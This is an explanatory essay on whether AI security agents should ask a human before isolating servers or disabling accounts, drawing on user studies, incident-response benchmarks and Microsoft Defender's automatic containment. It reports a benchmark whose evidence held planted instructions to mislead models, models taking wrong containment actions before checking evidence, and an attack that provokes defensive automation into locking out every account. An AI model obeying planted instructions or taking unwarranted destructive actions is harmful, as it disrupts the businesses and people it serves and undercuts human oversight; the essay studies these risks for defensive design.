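Missing records can also lead the system to rule out an explanation before the approver sees it. In AgentSOC's demonstration, a finance analyst's account tried to reach a database it had never used. The system considered a harmless misconfiguration, then ruled it out because its map showed no service or task connected with that account. In this scripted case, the account had been stolen. But if someone had set up a new reporting job and left it off the map, the system would have ruled out the correct explanation for the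 same reason. The approval request should still include such an explanation, along with the reason for doubting it.

An importance rating doesn't show how the effect of isolating a system varies with time. The same demonstration gives the database a criticality of 9 out of 10, which is quick to read but is the same at three in the morning as on the busiest shopping day of the year. An estimate of "about 10 orders" shows the approver how much would be lost by isolating the database tonight.

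The acquisition is probably the hardest item to record. Only a few people may know about it, and a detailed entry in the SOC's tools would be useful to a thief. The treasury team could mark the finance chief's account as essential until five o'clock and name someone to call, without describing the deal.

### A request for the finance chief's account

At 11:05 a.m. the chief executive might receive this request, through a channel outside the company's email and chat:

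> **Disable the finance chief's account and end all its sessions? Decide by 11:15 a.m.**
> If nobody answers, the account stays open and the request goes to the general counsel.
>
> **Signs of a thief:** At 11:00 someone signed in from a new device, in a country where this account has no history. They searched the mailbox for the payment instructions for today's acquisition.
>
> **Signs of the real finance chief:** The password and phone code were correct. The seller's lawyers are in that country.
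>
> **Not settled:** The travel system lists no trip, but executives often book elsewhere. The security lead is phoning the deal team.
>
> **If you disable it:** The finance chief loses email and may be unable to release the acquisition payment, due by 5 p.m. A deputy can release payments, but the bank hasn't confirmed the limit.
>
> **If you wait:** A thief could send colleagues false payment instructions at any moment.
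>
> **Smaller step:** End all sessions, require a new login, and ask the bank to phone the deputy before paying. A thief who can pass the phone check again gets back in.
>
> **To undo:** Re-enabling the account takes minutes. Nothing reverses a missed 5 p.m. deadline.
>
> **The agent recommends disabling the account** because whoever signed in has already passed the phone check once.
>
> Approve / Refuse / Take the smaller step / See the evidence

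The chief executive may not know what a session is, but can probably answer the question about the bank with one call, and that answer might matter more than further analysis of the login. The agent should also rewrite the request as the deadline approaches, because a mistake at 11:15 leaves almost six hours to find the finance chief and restore access, while one at 4:30 leaves half an hour.

### Evidence first or recommendation first

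Both samples put the agent's reasoning near the end. The case for this order rests partly on *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), in which 290 people judged whether sets of 16 words contained a given theme. A control group worked without AI. Three groups saw a recommendation that was right 70% of the time, alone, with an explanation, or with tools for exploring other interpretations. A fifth group could explore the evidence but saw no recommendation.

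Benk and Miller measured how much evidence people required before accepting a theme, using the criterion *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]. Here *H* is the share of real themes people accepted, *F* is the share of false themes they accepted, and *z* converts each share into a position on the normal curve. A lower *c* means people accept a theme on weaker evidence. A recommendation alone lowered *c* by 0.19 compared with the control group, and a recommendation with an explanation lowered it by 0.34. Evidence without a recommendation had no clear effect.

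Accuracy was about the same in every group, so the recommendations mainly changed which mistakes people made. If SOC approvers react in the same way, a recommendation would lead them to conclude from weaker evidence that an attack is happening, and adding an explanation wouldn't prevent this. But people took 48.5 seconds per puzzle with evidence alone, compared with 28.9 with a bare recommendation. The participants were members of the public solving word puzzles with nothing at stake.

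Doctors deciding under a countdown are a closer match for an approver at night. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave 35 trauma clinicians twelve simulated emergencies. For each one, the clinicians listened to a roughly 90-second report, then had 30 more seconds to finish deciding whether the patient needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. They had no AI support in some cases, a running summary of the findings in others, and the summary followed by a recommendation in the rest. A quarter of the recommendations were deliberately wrong.

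Clinicians' odds of making a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with the summary and recommendation as with no support (95% interval 1.21 to 2.70). The summary alone showed no clear benefit (odds ratio 1.26, 95% interval 0.79 to 1.98), but the experiment also found no clear difference between the two kinds of support. The experiment showed little harm from wrong recommendations. In the 71 decisions where clinicians were still working when one appeared, they changed a right answer to a wrong one only twice.

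There is reason to show the evidence before the recommendation, but an approver may move on before the recommendation appears. Clinicians did so in 134 of the 408 decisions that came with a recommendation. An approval request should therefore show everything at once, even if the recommendation sits at the bottom.

A stricter version makes people commit to an answer before they see the recommendation. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues tested this in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), using logic puzzles about treating sick aliens. In their first experiment, people working against a timer took 39 seconds per puzzle when the recommendation came first and 56 when it came after their own answer. In a second experiment with 316 people, those under time pressure accepted wrong or second-best advice more often when it came first, although overall accuracy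 was similar.

An extra seventeen seconds would be a minor delay at the approval step. But a request to isolate a server reveals the agent's recommendation in its first line. The retailer could instead list isolation, the smaller step and no action as equal choices, and reveal the agent's preference after the approver picks one. That might work well for a security lead, but could confuse a chief executive who sees one such request a year.

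### How to state uncertainty

When an agent expresses its confidence as a percentage, the meaning is often unclear. AgentSOC's demonstration gives three explanations scores of 0.74, 0.52 and 0.21. These add up to 1.47, so they can't be the probabilities of three competing explanations. Roy and Singh describe them as measures of how strongly the evidence supports each explanation, so an approver would be wrong to read 0.74 as a 74% chance of an attack.

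A confidence display on its own also did worst in the only experiment here that included security analysts. In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026), 12 analysts and 12 graduate students with a security background classified simulated alerts with four kinds of explanation. They were right 65% of the time with a confidence bar, 71% with a short written rationale, 78% when the display showed what would change the agent's conclusion, and 82% with a confidence bar that expanded into a rationale. Average times ranged only from 16.7 to 21.2 seconds.

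Each person saw only four alerts per display, so the exact percentages are unreliable, and nobody had to weigh an attack against lost business. The third display imposed the highest mental workload, but its main idea takes only one sentence in the payments request: "A confirmed migration would reverse the recommendation." That sentence also gives the security lead something useful to check before 3:04.

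More detail about uncertainty doesn't reliably help the approver. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, asked 192 people hard medical questions and gave them AI answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw an uncertainty score for the whole answer, another saw a score for each reasoning step, a third saw uncertain words highlighted, and a control group saw no uncertainty information. None of the displays improved accuracy. Highlighting words raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%, and scoring each step cut the share of questions on which people opened a source link from 56% to 32%.

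Vague caution doesn't seem to help. According to *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), earlier research found that hedged wording made people less confident and less likely to accept AI answers, without making them more accurate. "This may possibly be an attack" would probably affect an approver the same way. A specific statement such as "The hosting team hasn't answered" at least tells the approver what information is missing and who could provide it.

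Adding the agent's track record to the request could help. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* also cites a finding by Rechkemmer and Yin that the accuracy people observe affects their acceptance of AI answers more than the AI's stated confidence. A SOC could write "14 of the last 20 laptops isolated on this kind of evidence had an intruder". There may be no past cases for the payments server, and the request should then show that instead of using the laptop figure.

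### What belongs behind a link

The full log, the agent's list of steps and the technical details of the address can go behind "See the evidence". In *ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025), 13 people classified network alerts using either all the available measurements or a selection chosen by an AI assistant. Both versions showed evidence for and against each type of attack, without a recommendation. With the selection, accuracy rose from 65.4% to 86.5%, and the average time per alert fell from 187 seconds to 142.

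When people could switch between the selection and the full data, accuracy fell back to 65.4%. That version always came last, so tiredness may explain some of the drop. Only one of the 13 participants had used an intrusion detection system before, and an experienced analyst might make better use of the full data. The assistant also has to select the right facts, because people can't weigh the ones it leaves out.

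Long records of an agent's work cause similar problems. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people missed errors in these records and felt overwhelmed. A redesigned display raised people's confidence, especially when they were wrong, and its prominent green ticks may have contributed. Ticks beside "calendar checked" and "owner contacted" could similarly mislead an approver if the calendar was out of date and the owner never answered.

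A SOC shouldn't choose a layout just because approvers like it. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), users welcomed the explanations and looked at them, but this didn't significantly change how often users accepted the AI's advice or how confident they were in their decisions. A better test is to give approvers past incidents with known outcomes, including some false alarms, and count the wrong decisions they make with each layout.

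Details about the model can usually come later as well. Mastrianni and colleagues asked 19 physicians what they would consider in an emergency. Of these, 17 chose the recommended treatment, 15 chose the patient information behind it, and only 3 chose the model's performance. But any fact that could reverse the decision belongs on the first screen. In Rajhans's study, 42% of participants said that with the confidence bar they "glanced but rarely inspected details". If the calendar's last update were behind the link, many approvers would probably never see it.

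## The case for asking first

An approval request is only worth sending if the person who receives it can add something. People who want the agent to ask before every high-impact action think the person usually can, because somebody in the business knows things that aren't in the agent's records. They also argue that wrongful containment can do as much harm as an attack, and that someone with authority must be accountable for the interruption. They would still let the agent investigate and take low-impact actions without approval.

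### What the agent doesn't know

Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 SOC staff at 17 organisations for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*. They spoke to seven analysts, nine security engineers, six managers or security chiefs, and three red teamers, who attack their own organisation's systems to find weaknesses. All the participants had used language models. In sessions that averaged 79 minutes, participants listed possible uses for the models, ranked them by impact and feasibility, drew an ideal workflow and then argued against their own design.

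One SOC manager had seen a mistake similar to the one the retailer has to worry about. A model kept flagging the organisation's nightly backups as suspicious because large encrypted transfers at night look like data theft, and it had no information about the backup schedule. If the model had been able to isolate machines, it might have repeatedly stopped the backups, leaving the organisation without the copies it would need after a ransomware attack.

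Giving the model the backup schedule would fix this mistake. About half of the interviewees blamed such errors on missing context, and one engineer blamed SOCs for failing to supply the right data. But supplying it is hard when a company's security products don't work together, and each fix covers only the exceptions somebody thought to record. A company may also deliberately keep an acquisition out of the SOC's tools, but an approver can phone someone who knows about it.

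The interviewees disagreed about letting models respond to attacks on their own. Analyst A4 considered automated actions too risky. Analyst A1 thought delay was the greater risk and said, "If an account is accidentally locked, it's not a big deal", because an administrator can unlock it the next day. Their jobs may explain some of the difference. A4 works for a provider that runs security for other companies, so a mistake interrupts a customer's business, while A1 works in-house.

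A1 is probably right about most accounts, but for the finance chief, the next day is too late. A1's argument therefore supports automatic action where a mistake is easy to reverse, and a policy of asking first can allow that.

Most interviewees preferred models that assist people over models that act alone. The security chiefs put more weight on automation, because people can't keep up with the number of alerts. One of them, at a company with more than 150,000 employees, already used a language model to sort "impossible traveller" alerts, which appear when an account signs in from two distant places within an implausibly short time. The finance chief's login could trigger one of these alerts. An agent can sort the alert without asking anyone, but people disagree about whether it should need approval to disable the account.

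These are opinions from volunteers, 19 of whom work in Europe. They were asked to draw an ideal workflow built around a language model, which may have made them more optimistic. The interviews document what practitioners have seen and fear, but can't show how often models make mistakes.

### How often models are wrong

Recent models can be very good at deciding whether an alert is real. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026) gave models 135 network alerts along with the recorded traffic. GPT-5 judged 98% of the first 100 correctly and 97% of the other 35, and it never mistook a false alarm for an attack. Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 96% and 89%.

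Models can do much worse at the same kind of task when the data is different. In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) split logs of computer activity into chunks and asked models whether each contained an attack. On one dataset, GPT-5 wrongly flagged 12 of 145 harmless chunks and Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 116, though both caught all five attacks. Judging by the models' explanations, many of the false alarms came from unusual names and large volumes of activity, which nightly backups might also produce.

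*SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) used 794 simulated cases to test an incident-response agent built by the researchers' own team at Amazon. The agent missed only 14 of 475 attacks but mistook 85 of 319 harmless cases (27%) for attacks. The paper's breakdown by type of attack implies about 100 false alarms, so the true rate may be somewhat higher.

A 27% error rate on harmless cases matters more in a SOC than in the test, because most of a SOC's alerts are false. Suppose 1,000 alerts include 50 real attacks. At the test's error rates, the agent would identify about 49 of the attacks and mistake about 253 of the 950 harmless alerts for attacks. If it isolated a machine each time, it would isolate roughly five uncompromised machines for every compromised one. This is a rough estimate, and everyday false alarms may be easier to dismiss than the ones in the test.

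People make these mistakes too. According to Begimher and colleagues, tier 2 analysts under time pressure typically catch 85–90% of attacks and dismiss 70–80% of false alarms. Those figures come from SOC operations, so the comparison is loose, but the agent dismissed false alarms at a rate within the human range and missed fewer attacks. The approver is more useful for calling the hosting team to find out whether there is a migration than for reading logs, since it would be hard to argue that people read them better.

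Investigating a whole incident is harder than judging one alert. Jajodia and colleagues also gave 11 models 25 training exercises, with 229 questions about network traffic, malicious files, phishing emails and computer memory. The best model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, answered an average of 82% of each exercise's questions correctly, but got every answer right in only 8 of the 25 exercises. Some mistakes led to others. For example, a model that failed to extract a malicious file couldn't answer later questions about it. A security agent could similarly be right that an attack is happening but wrong about which account the attacker controls.

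In *SecRespond*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on what to do after a break-in. They gave 23 models copies of the disks from 10 compromised servers, along with the security alerts, and asked each model to explain the attack and plan the repairs. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, with 79.0% of the points for finding problems and 65.7% for planning, although its average excludes one server it refused to work on. GPT-5.5 scored 70.7% and 36.0%. No model found and fixed everything on any server.

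The plans usually started with a correct step but stopped too early. They rarely included a check that normal services still worked after the repairs, which the retailer would care about most. Better instructions may fix much of this. When Wang and colleagues gave the models written routines based on an incident-response team's experience, GPT-5.4's planning score on one server rose from 26% to 83%. The same routines made another model worse on two servers.

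Only *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) let models carry out containment. In simulated incidents, four models could isolate machines, block web domains and reset accounts while the attack continued. Some of the evidence contained instructions planted to mislead them. Each model handled 40 incidents, with up to 15 steps per incident.

| Model | Incidents where it contained anything | Incidents with at least one wrong containment action | Wrong action, as a share of incidents where it contained anything |
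|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 83% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 72% |

Barnes credits Claude Sonnet 4.5 with more restraint because it first acted at about step 11 on average, compared with step 4 for GPT-5.2. That restraint is less impressive given the last column, which is calculated from the other two. Claude took containment actions less often, but when it did, it was about as likely as DeepSeek or Gemini to include a wrong action.

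When the models acted, they always identified the real threat, but they also contained other targets, taking about four wrong actions for every ten correct ones. They took roughly half of all containment actions before looking at trustworthy evidence about the target. An approval gate could help with this kind of error, because the approver can accept the isolation of the compromised server and refuse the rest. But the request would need to show the evidence for each target separately.

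The percentages may not carry over to a real SOC. All the incidents followed one pattern, from a phishing email to data theft, and no human analysts took the test for comparison. The scoring didn't penalise a model for failing to contain an attack. The instructions also listed every containment tool with examples, which may have encouraged the models to use those tools.

None of these tests covers the best models available at the end of 2026, and newer models will probably make fewer mistakes. That would weaken the case for asking first, but even a better model would have no information about an acquisition that nobody recorded. Overall accuracy can also be misleading, because an agent could reach 99% precision across thousands of laptops without ever having faced a decision about the payments server.

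### Two defences that locked out the wrong people

Defensive actions have caused harm without involving a language model. In April 2025, people lost access to their accounts in Microsoft Entra, a service companies use to manage logins. *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025) describes one affected administrator's experience and quotes an explanation from Microsoft's support staff.

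Microsoft had discovered on Friday 18 April that it was storing some users' refresh tokens, which keep people signed in, when it should have stored only information about the tokens. It cancelled the tokens as a precaution, but this accidentally generated alerts that the users' credentials might have leaked, and Entra blocked the administrator's account in response. TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts* reports that one user's error message mentioned a conditional access policy, a rule that companies use to control who can sign in. Microsoft had no indication that anyone had gained unauthorised access to the tokens.

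The administrator was locked out on Saturday 19 April, although Microsoft dated the alerts to the 20th. The administrator suspected a false alarm but reset the password, which unblocked the account.

Requiring approval at Microsoft probably wouldn't have prevented this. Cancelling the exposed tokens was sensible, and the request would probably not have mentioned the false alerts, since nobody expected them. Requiring approval at each affected company, after the alert but before the block, would have had a better chance. An approver who saw only "leaked credentials" might well have agreed to block the account. But if the request had also shown that Microsoft had just cancelled the account's tokens and that nobody had signed in from an unfamiliar place, the approver might have asked for a new password and left the account open.

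But the alerts arrived early on a holiday weekend, and few companies would treat blocking one ordinary account as a high-impact action. The administrator's company had only one blocked account, while others reported several. A shared supplier's mistake can do a lot of damage across its customers even when no single customer sees enough to trigger an approval request.

The second incident was an outage caused by a person at Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company. On 6 February 2025, an employee was responding to a report of a phishing site hosted on R2, the company's file-storage service. The employee should have disabled only the storage linked to the site but instead disabled the gateway that handles requests from all R2 customers.

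Every R2 operation failed for 59 minutes, and Cloudflare's video and image services couldn't accept uploads. Staff needed half an hour to find the cause. They then couldn't turn the gateway back on themselves because their administration tool relied on R2, so they had to call in another team with deeper access to the systems.

A second person would probably have refused if asked to "disable file storage for all customers", but the request might not have been that informative. Cloudflare's system for handling abuse reports wasn't set up to recognise the company's own accounts, so a request based on its records might have shown an unfamiliar account name and a phishing complaint. The approver could then have made the same mistake as the employee.

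A person was already making the decision, and that wasn't enough. As immediate fixes, Cloudflare added a rule that prevents anyone from disabling services in its internal accounts this way and removed the abuse-review screen's option to disable products. It also planned to limit such actions to fewer senior staff and to require a second person's approval for unusual ones. For an action that is never right, a deny rule is safer than an approval gate because it works even when everyone is tired or misinformed.

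The failed recovery also shows why an agent should check what its reconnection tool depends on before it gives a time estimate in an approval request. "Reconnecting takes about 10 minutes" is wrong if the tool needs the server that the agent wants to isolate.

### Who answers for the interruption

A security chief interviewed by Thurner and colleagues asked whether the analyst, the SOC manager, the security chief or the vendor would be responsible for a model's mistake. Customers wouldn't care about the technology, the interviewee said. "They want accountability." If a named executive approves isolating the payments server, the retailer at least knows who decided to stop sales and on what evidence.

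NIST's incident guide supports naming in advance who may shut systems down. But organisations adapt the guidance to their own needs, and it doesn't require a person to approve each high-impact action as it arises. A company could follow it and still authorise the agent in advance to take such actions.

The European Union's AI Act probably doesn't require approval here either. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, including those used as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure. However, its recitals, which guide how courts read the law but don't create duties, exclude components intended solely for cybersecurity from that category. An agent that only defends the retailer's network therefore seems to fall outside this requirement, although one that also evaluated employees' performance could fall under a separate high-risk category.

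Practitioners seem unsure what regulation applies. One of the European interviewees in the study by Thurner and colleagues believed there were no regulations at all, and another thought regulation could block automated response altogether. A company that wants clear responsibility can't rely on the law to provide it, so it should write down who may approve which actions.

Accountability is also a weaker argument for asking first than it may appear. An executive who authorises a kind of action in January can answer for it in July, just as companies already expect people to answer for the policies they write. Supporters of asking first can reply that the executive didn't know in January about an acquisition in July. But that reply only works if the later approval is a real decision. An approver who has ten minutes, a misleading summary and no way to check it may be blamed for the agent's mistake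 without having had much chance to prevent it.

### The objection that asking is too slow

The most serious objection to asking first is that attackers can move within minutes, while an approver may be asleep. Many practitioners share the underlying worry. Thurner and colleagues found that most interviewees wanted models to err towards false alarms, because a missed attack can be far worse than a false alarm.

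Their answer to the objection is that they wanted oversensitive models because a person would check the alarms before anything serious happened. One red teamer said that models should lean towards false positives and leave the final verification to humans. A false alarm about the payments server takes a person a few minutes to review, but the business loses sales if the agent isolates the server straight away. Making the agent more sensitive and also removing the approval step would increase the risk of wrongful containment in two ways.

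Barnes applied a similar judgement when scoring the simulated incidents, penalising wrong containment but not failure to contain. The reasoning was that SOCs train junior analysts in much the same way, since isolating the wrong server can take a business offline. Without this penalty, a model could score well by containing everything.

Supporters can also point out that few actions need approval. The retailer's agent could investigate, isolate laptops and end suspicious sessions without asking, and seek approval only for actions on a short list of critical systems and accounts. While it waits for an answer about the payments server, it could block the unknown address to close that connection, if the retailer has classified the block as low-impact.

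A quick action can also take a long time to reverse. At Cloudflare, the mistaken command took effect within two minutes and the outage lasted almost an hour. Spending ten minutes to find out what the gateway did would have been worthwhile, particularly because the phishing complaint was routine.

The reply works less well when an attacker can finish before an approver answers. If ransomware is about to encrypt the payments server and its standby, blocking one address may do nothing, and a ten-minute wait could leave the retailer with weeks of recovery work. To keep a person making the decision, the retailer would have to pay for approvers who are awake at 2:54 a.m. and authorized to act at once.

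## The case for containing first and reviewing afterwards

Some specialists want the agent to isolate a machine immediately and alert someone afterwards, because the harm from a needless isolation is easier to undo than the harm from a delay. If the agent isolates a laptop that was never attacked, an analyst can reconnect it, and one employee loses part of a morning. If a thief copies the customer database while the agent waits for approval, nobody can get the data back. Restoring encrypted servers can take weeks, and it may fail if the attacker also reached the backups.

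Reviewing afterwards can also be easier than approving beforehand. At 2:54 a.m. the retailer's security lead has ten minutes, and the company may lose more data during every phone call. Once the server is offline, the security lead can wait for the hosting team to call back, although the shop loses sales in the meantime. Robert Enderle, an IT consultant interviewed for CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026), says isolation also preserves evidence. An isolated machine stays on and connected to the security tools, so it keeps the memory that pulling the power plug would erase. Enderle also says isolation stops attackers from destroying logs, although malicious software already on the machine could still do that.

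Johannes Ullrich, dean of research at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told CSO Online that automatic isolation matters most where security teams are short-staffed. Without it, an attack at night may go uncontained until morning. Microsoft describes an attack on a medical research lab that began at about 4 a.m. on a Friday in August 2023, when intruders reset the password of the lab's default administrator account. Microsoft's software contained the compromised account before the intruders did any damage.

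The case for containing first assumes that the interruption is short and that somebody can undo it. That is usually true for a laptop, but less often for a payments server.

### How automatic attack disruption works

The software that protected the lab was automatic attack disruption, a feature of Microsoft Defender that contains attacks without asking anyone first. According to Microsoft, it combines several kinds of machine learning, including small language models built for narrow tasks. It is more specialised than an agent that plans its own investigation, but it takes many of the same containment actions. The process runs as follows:

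1. Defender links alerts from computers, accounts, email and cloud applications into a single incident. An odd login means little by itself, but it means much more if the same account then collects passwords from three machines.
2. It identifies the accounts and machines that the attacker controls and is using to spread.
3. It chooses containment actions and carries them out.
4. Staff review the incident, which carries an "Attack Disruption" tag, and release the accounts and machines when they think it is safe.

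Defender can disable an account or only restrict it on protected machines. It can also cut off a machine in two ways. In the older method, called device contain, other protected machines stop communicating with the suspect machine. In the newer one, automatic isolation, which Microsoft added as a preview in May 2026, security software on the suspect machine blocks almost all traffic. trackr.live's blog analysis *Defender’s Auto-Isolate Preview* points out that device contain works even on machines without Defender. But it does little for a compromised laptop in a café, where no protected machines are nearby to refuse its traffic.

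Microsoft's *How cyberattackers exploit domain controllers using ransomware* (2025) describes an attack on a manufacturer that shows why approval might be too slow even when people answer each request quickly. Defender first contained an ordinary account that the attacker was using to collect passwords. The attacker then used a stolen administrator account to enter a domain controller, a server that checks logins for a whole Windows network. There the attacker created two more administrator accounts and tried to run ransomware. Defender contained the stolen administrator account, one of the new accounts and the attacker's machine. The attacker then logged in with the other new account and started encrypting machines across the network, so Defender contained that account and restricted the domain controller.

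With an approval gate, analysts would have had to answer three requests promptly during one attack, the last of them after encryption had begun. But Defender did not act on the last account until the attacker used it, and an analyst who checked for newly created administrators might have found it sooner. Microsoft's newer predictive shielding feature is meant to close this gap by restricting the accounts an attacker is likely to use next. That could stop an attack earlier, but it would also, by design, restrict some accounts that no attacker has touched.

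### 128 seconds at QNET

In 2026 Microsoft published a timeline of an attack on QNET, a direct-selling company with a small SOC. An employee opened a malicious file, which used a legitimate Windows program called mshta.exe to fetch more malicious code from the internet.

| Time | What happened | Seconds since detection |
|---|---|---|
| 09:23:20 | The fetched code ran, and two parts of Defender detected it within the same second | 0 |
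| 09:25:02 | Defender decided to isolate the machine | 102 |
| 09:25:16 | It started the isolation | 116 |
| 09:25:28 | The isolation was complete | 128 |

Defender spent 80% of the time between detection and isolation reaching a decision. An approval gate would have added its delay after that, at 09:25:02. If an approver had answered in one minute, the isolation would have finished 188 seconds after detection. If the approver had answered at the end of a ten-minute limit, it would have finished at 09:35:28, about twelve minutes after detection.

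Microsoft saw no malicious activity after the isolation and no attempt to reach other machines before or after it. It argues that waiting for a person could have given the attacker time to steal passwords and secure a way back in. That is possible, but the timeline doesn't show when the attacker would have acted next. The malicious code might have fetched its next part within seconds, or the attacker might have left the machine alone until the following week. To measure the effect of a human delay, researchers would need to compare similar attacks contained after different delays, but this is a single success that Microsoft picked for a product announcement.

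The 128 seconds also leave out the time before detection. Microsoft gives two different times for the opening of the file, one between 08:30 and 09:22 and the other at about 09:23:20. If the earlier time is right, the attacker may have had a foothold for up to 53 minutes before Defender raised an alert. In that case, another minute for approval might have mattered much less than faster detection.

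More importantly, the QNET machine was a workstation, which most supporters of asking first would let the agent isolate anyway. The case is decent evidence that automatic isolation can work quickly on workstations, but it barely helps settle whether the agent should isolate the payments server without approval.

### What 99% precision means

Microsoft says that it keeps its confidence in containment actions at 99% or higher, based on real production data. By confidence it means precision, the share of the actions taken that concerned a real attack:

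precision = correct containments ÷ all containments

At 99% precision, ten of every 1,000 containments would be wrong. If all ten were laptops, and each mistake kept an employee from working for two hours, the company would lose 20 hours of work. Most companies would accept that loss in exchange for 990 correct containments. But if one of the ten were a retailer's payments server on the busiest shopping day of the year, that mistake would probably cost the retailer more than the other nine combined.

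Overall precision can also hide poor results on servers. Suppose 980 of the containments involve laptops and 20 involve critical servers, with five mistakes in each group. Overall precision is still 99%, but a quarter of the server containments are wrong.

Microsoft has a reason to expect better results on critical servers. DorFenigshtein (2025) explains in *Discover how automatic attack disruption protects critical assets while ensuring business continuity* that systems such as domain controllers have less routine activity, so an alert on one is more likely to be real. Microsoft's critical-asset framework therefore identifies what each machine does and applies detection rules for that role. Microsoft gives the example of activity that is routine on a general-purpose server but can be a sign of an intruder on a domain controller.

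However, the framework uses part of this advantage to act earlier. According to DorFenigshtein, it stopped attacks several days sooner in 40% of the incidents that triggered it, and in another 40% it acted on weak signals that Defender used to miss. Acting on weaker signals can cancel out the gain in precision, and DorFenigshtein doesn't give a separate precision figure for critical assets.

Microsoft first runs new detectors in audit mode, where they record what they would have done without doing it, and then releases them gradually. This is a sensible way to find mistakes before they hurt anyone. But the 99% figure also depends on how Microsoft decides which detections were right. It combines expert review with machine learning and the linking of signals across its products. Similar methods trigger the containment, so the two could make the same mistakes. For example, if the detector mistakes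 a backup job for theft, the system that grades it might do the same and count the detection as correct.

The claimed figure has also varied. In April 2025 Microsoft wrote that Defender disrupted ransomware only when it was more than 99.99% confident that an attack was under way. If that figure measures precision, it would mean one mistake in 10,000 containments instead of one in 100. The two figures may describe different things, since software can correctly detect an attack and still contain the wrong account, as the models in Barnes's simulated incidents often did.

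Precision doesn't account for missed attacks. If attackers compromised 2,000 machines and Defender correctly contained 990, it would miss 1,010 but could still have 99% precision. Prinos and Brush (2026) provide some evidence about misses in *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap*. They built a network of eight machines, attacked it repeatedly with automated software, and left Defender's automatic response on its default setting. In the later tests, when Defender contained any account, it was essentially only the one through which the attack had started. Defender did not contain several others that the attacker used, including administrators' accounts.

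Defender did much better in some of Prinos and Brush's early trials. Alerts from previous attacks had piled up, and Defender contained accounts, isolated machines and stopped so much of the attack that several tests produced almost no data. Prinos and Brush then began clearing old alerts between tests, which may have made Defender less sensitive than it would be in a company under sustained attack. They had also turned off its cloud-based protection. The number of blocked actions rose from 111 in one baseline test to 991 in another two days later, with no change to the settings, and leftover alerts might also explain part of that increase. Both researchers work for Horizon3.ai, which sells the attack software they used and so benefits when defences appear weak. Results from their small network can't provide a general miss rate, but they give a company good reason to run its own tests repeatedly.

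### Where Microsoft limits automatic action

When Microsoft introduced automatic isolation, it offered the feature only for end-user workstations, such as the QNET one. iTnews' *Microsoft trials automatic device isolation from network in Defender for Endpoint* reports that the isolation ends by itself after a set period, and that staff can end it sooner. The time limit prevents a mistaken isolation from keeping someone offline for days if staff forget to lift it, but it could also reconnect an infected machine that nobody has examined. A SOC that relies on the time limit therefore needs to finish its review before the isolation ends.

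Companies can also make isolation selective by listing programs and network addresses that should stay reachable. According to trackr.live, automatic isolation follows the exceptions already set for manual isolation. An exception for backup software might be harmless, but a broad one could leave the attacker a connection out of the machine. These lists would be worth reviewing, since an analyst who isolates a machine by hand can notice a bad exception, while automatic isolation applies it without that check.

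Defender uses narrower blocks for some critical assets. *Automatic attack disruption* (AvivSharon, 2025) names domain controllers and the servers that give machines their network addresses and help them find each other. Fully isolating one of these could disrupt the whole business, so Defender blocks only the network functions the attacker is using and keeps the essential ones running. Defender restricted the manufacturer's domain controller this way.

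The retailer's payments server may get less help. In May 2025, DorFenigshtein listed SQL servers, a common type of database server, among future additions to the critical-asset framework. Automatic isolation also still seems to be unavailable for servers. Releasebot's *Microsoft Defender XDR Updates & Release Notes* (2026), last updated on 26 November 2026, lists no change extending it beyond workstations or ending the preview. This is weak evidence, because the feed could have missed a change Microsoft announced elsewhere.

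At 2:50 a.m., Defender might disable the administrator's account and leave the payments server connected. It might also use the older "device contain" action, which still covers servers, according to trackr.live. The website's machines, if they run Defender, could then stop sending orders to the database while the database kept sending records to the unknown address, and the retailer would lose both sales and data. Limiting one action doesn't help much if another can interrupt the same service.

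Microsoft's limits on automatic isolation partly support the case for asking first. Although the company claims 99% precision and provides an undo button, it didn't offer to isolate servers automatically, and it says that fully isolating critical systems can disrupt a business. But where supporters of asking first would send an approval request, Microsoft applies a smaller automatic block. If that block stops the attack and the server keeps working, nobody has to choose between losing data and losing sales. People would then decide only whether to take the server fully offline, with less pressure to answer within minutes.

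Customers can add their own limits. Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* explains how to exempt particular accounts, device groups or network addresses, though Microsoft advises against it. An exemption for the finance chief would prevent a wrongful lockout on the day of the acquisition, but it would also protect a thief who had taken over the account. For domain controllers and similar systems, Microsoft has previewed a setting that lets a company specify which remote response actions are possible. Nobody can change the setting after installation, so an intruder with a stolen administrator's account can't allow more actions.

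Defender's attack disruption acts without manual approval even at the several "semi" automation levels, according to Microsoft's setup instructions. Companies can easily misread these levels because Microsoft describes them as requiring approval for some or all repairs, and a SOC manager could reasonably assume that containment needs approval too. To exempt a group of devices, the company has to choose "no automated response", which also turns off other automatic investigation and repair for that group.

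### When people can't undo the action

An attacker can exploit a system that contains first and reviews afterwards. *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption* (Enriquez, 2026) describes a technique in which an intruder behaves suspiciously to make the defensive software shut down the company's own access. CSO Online reports that Enriquez tested it on a network with 18 user accounts by imitating an intruder on several of them. Defender disabled all 18, including the local domain administrator's, which locked everyone out of the domain.

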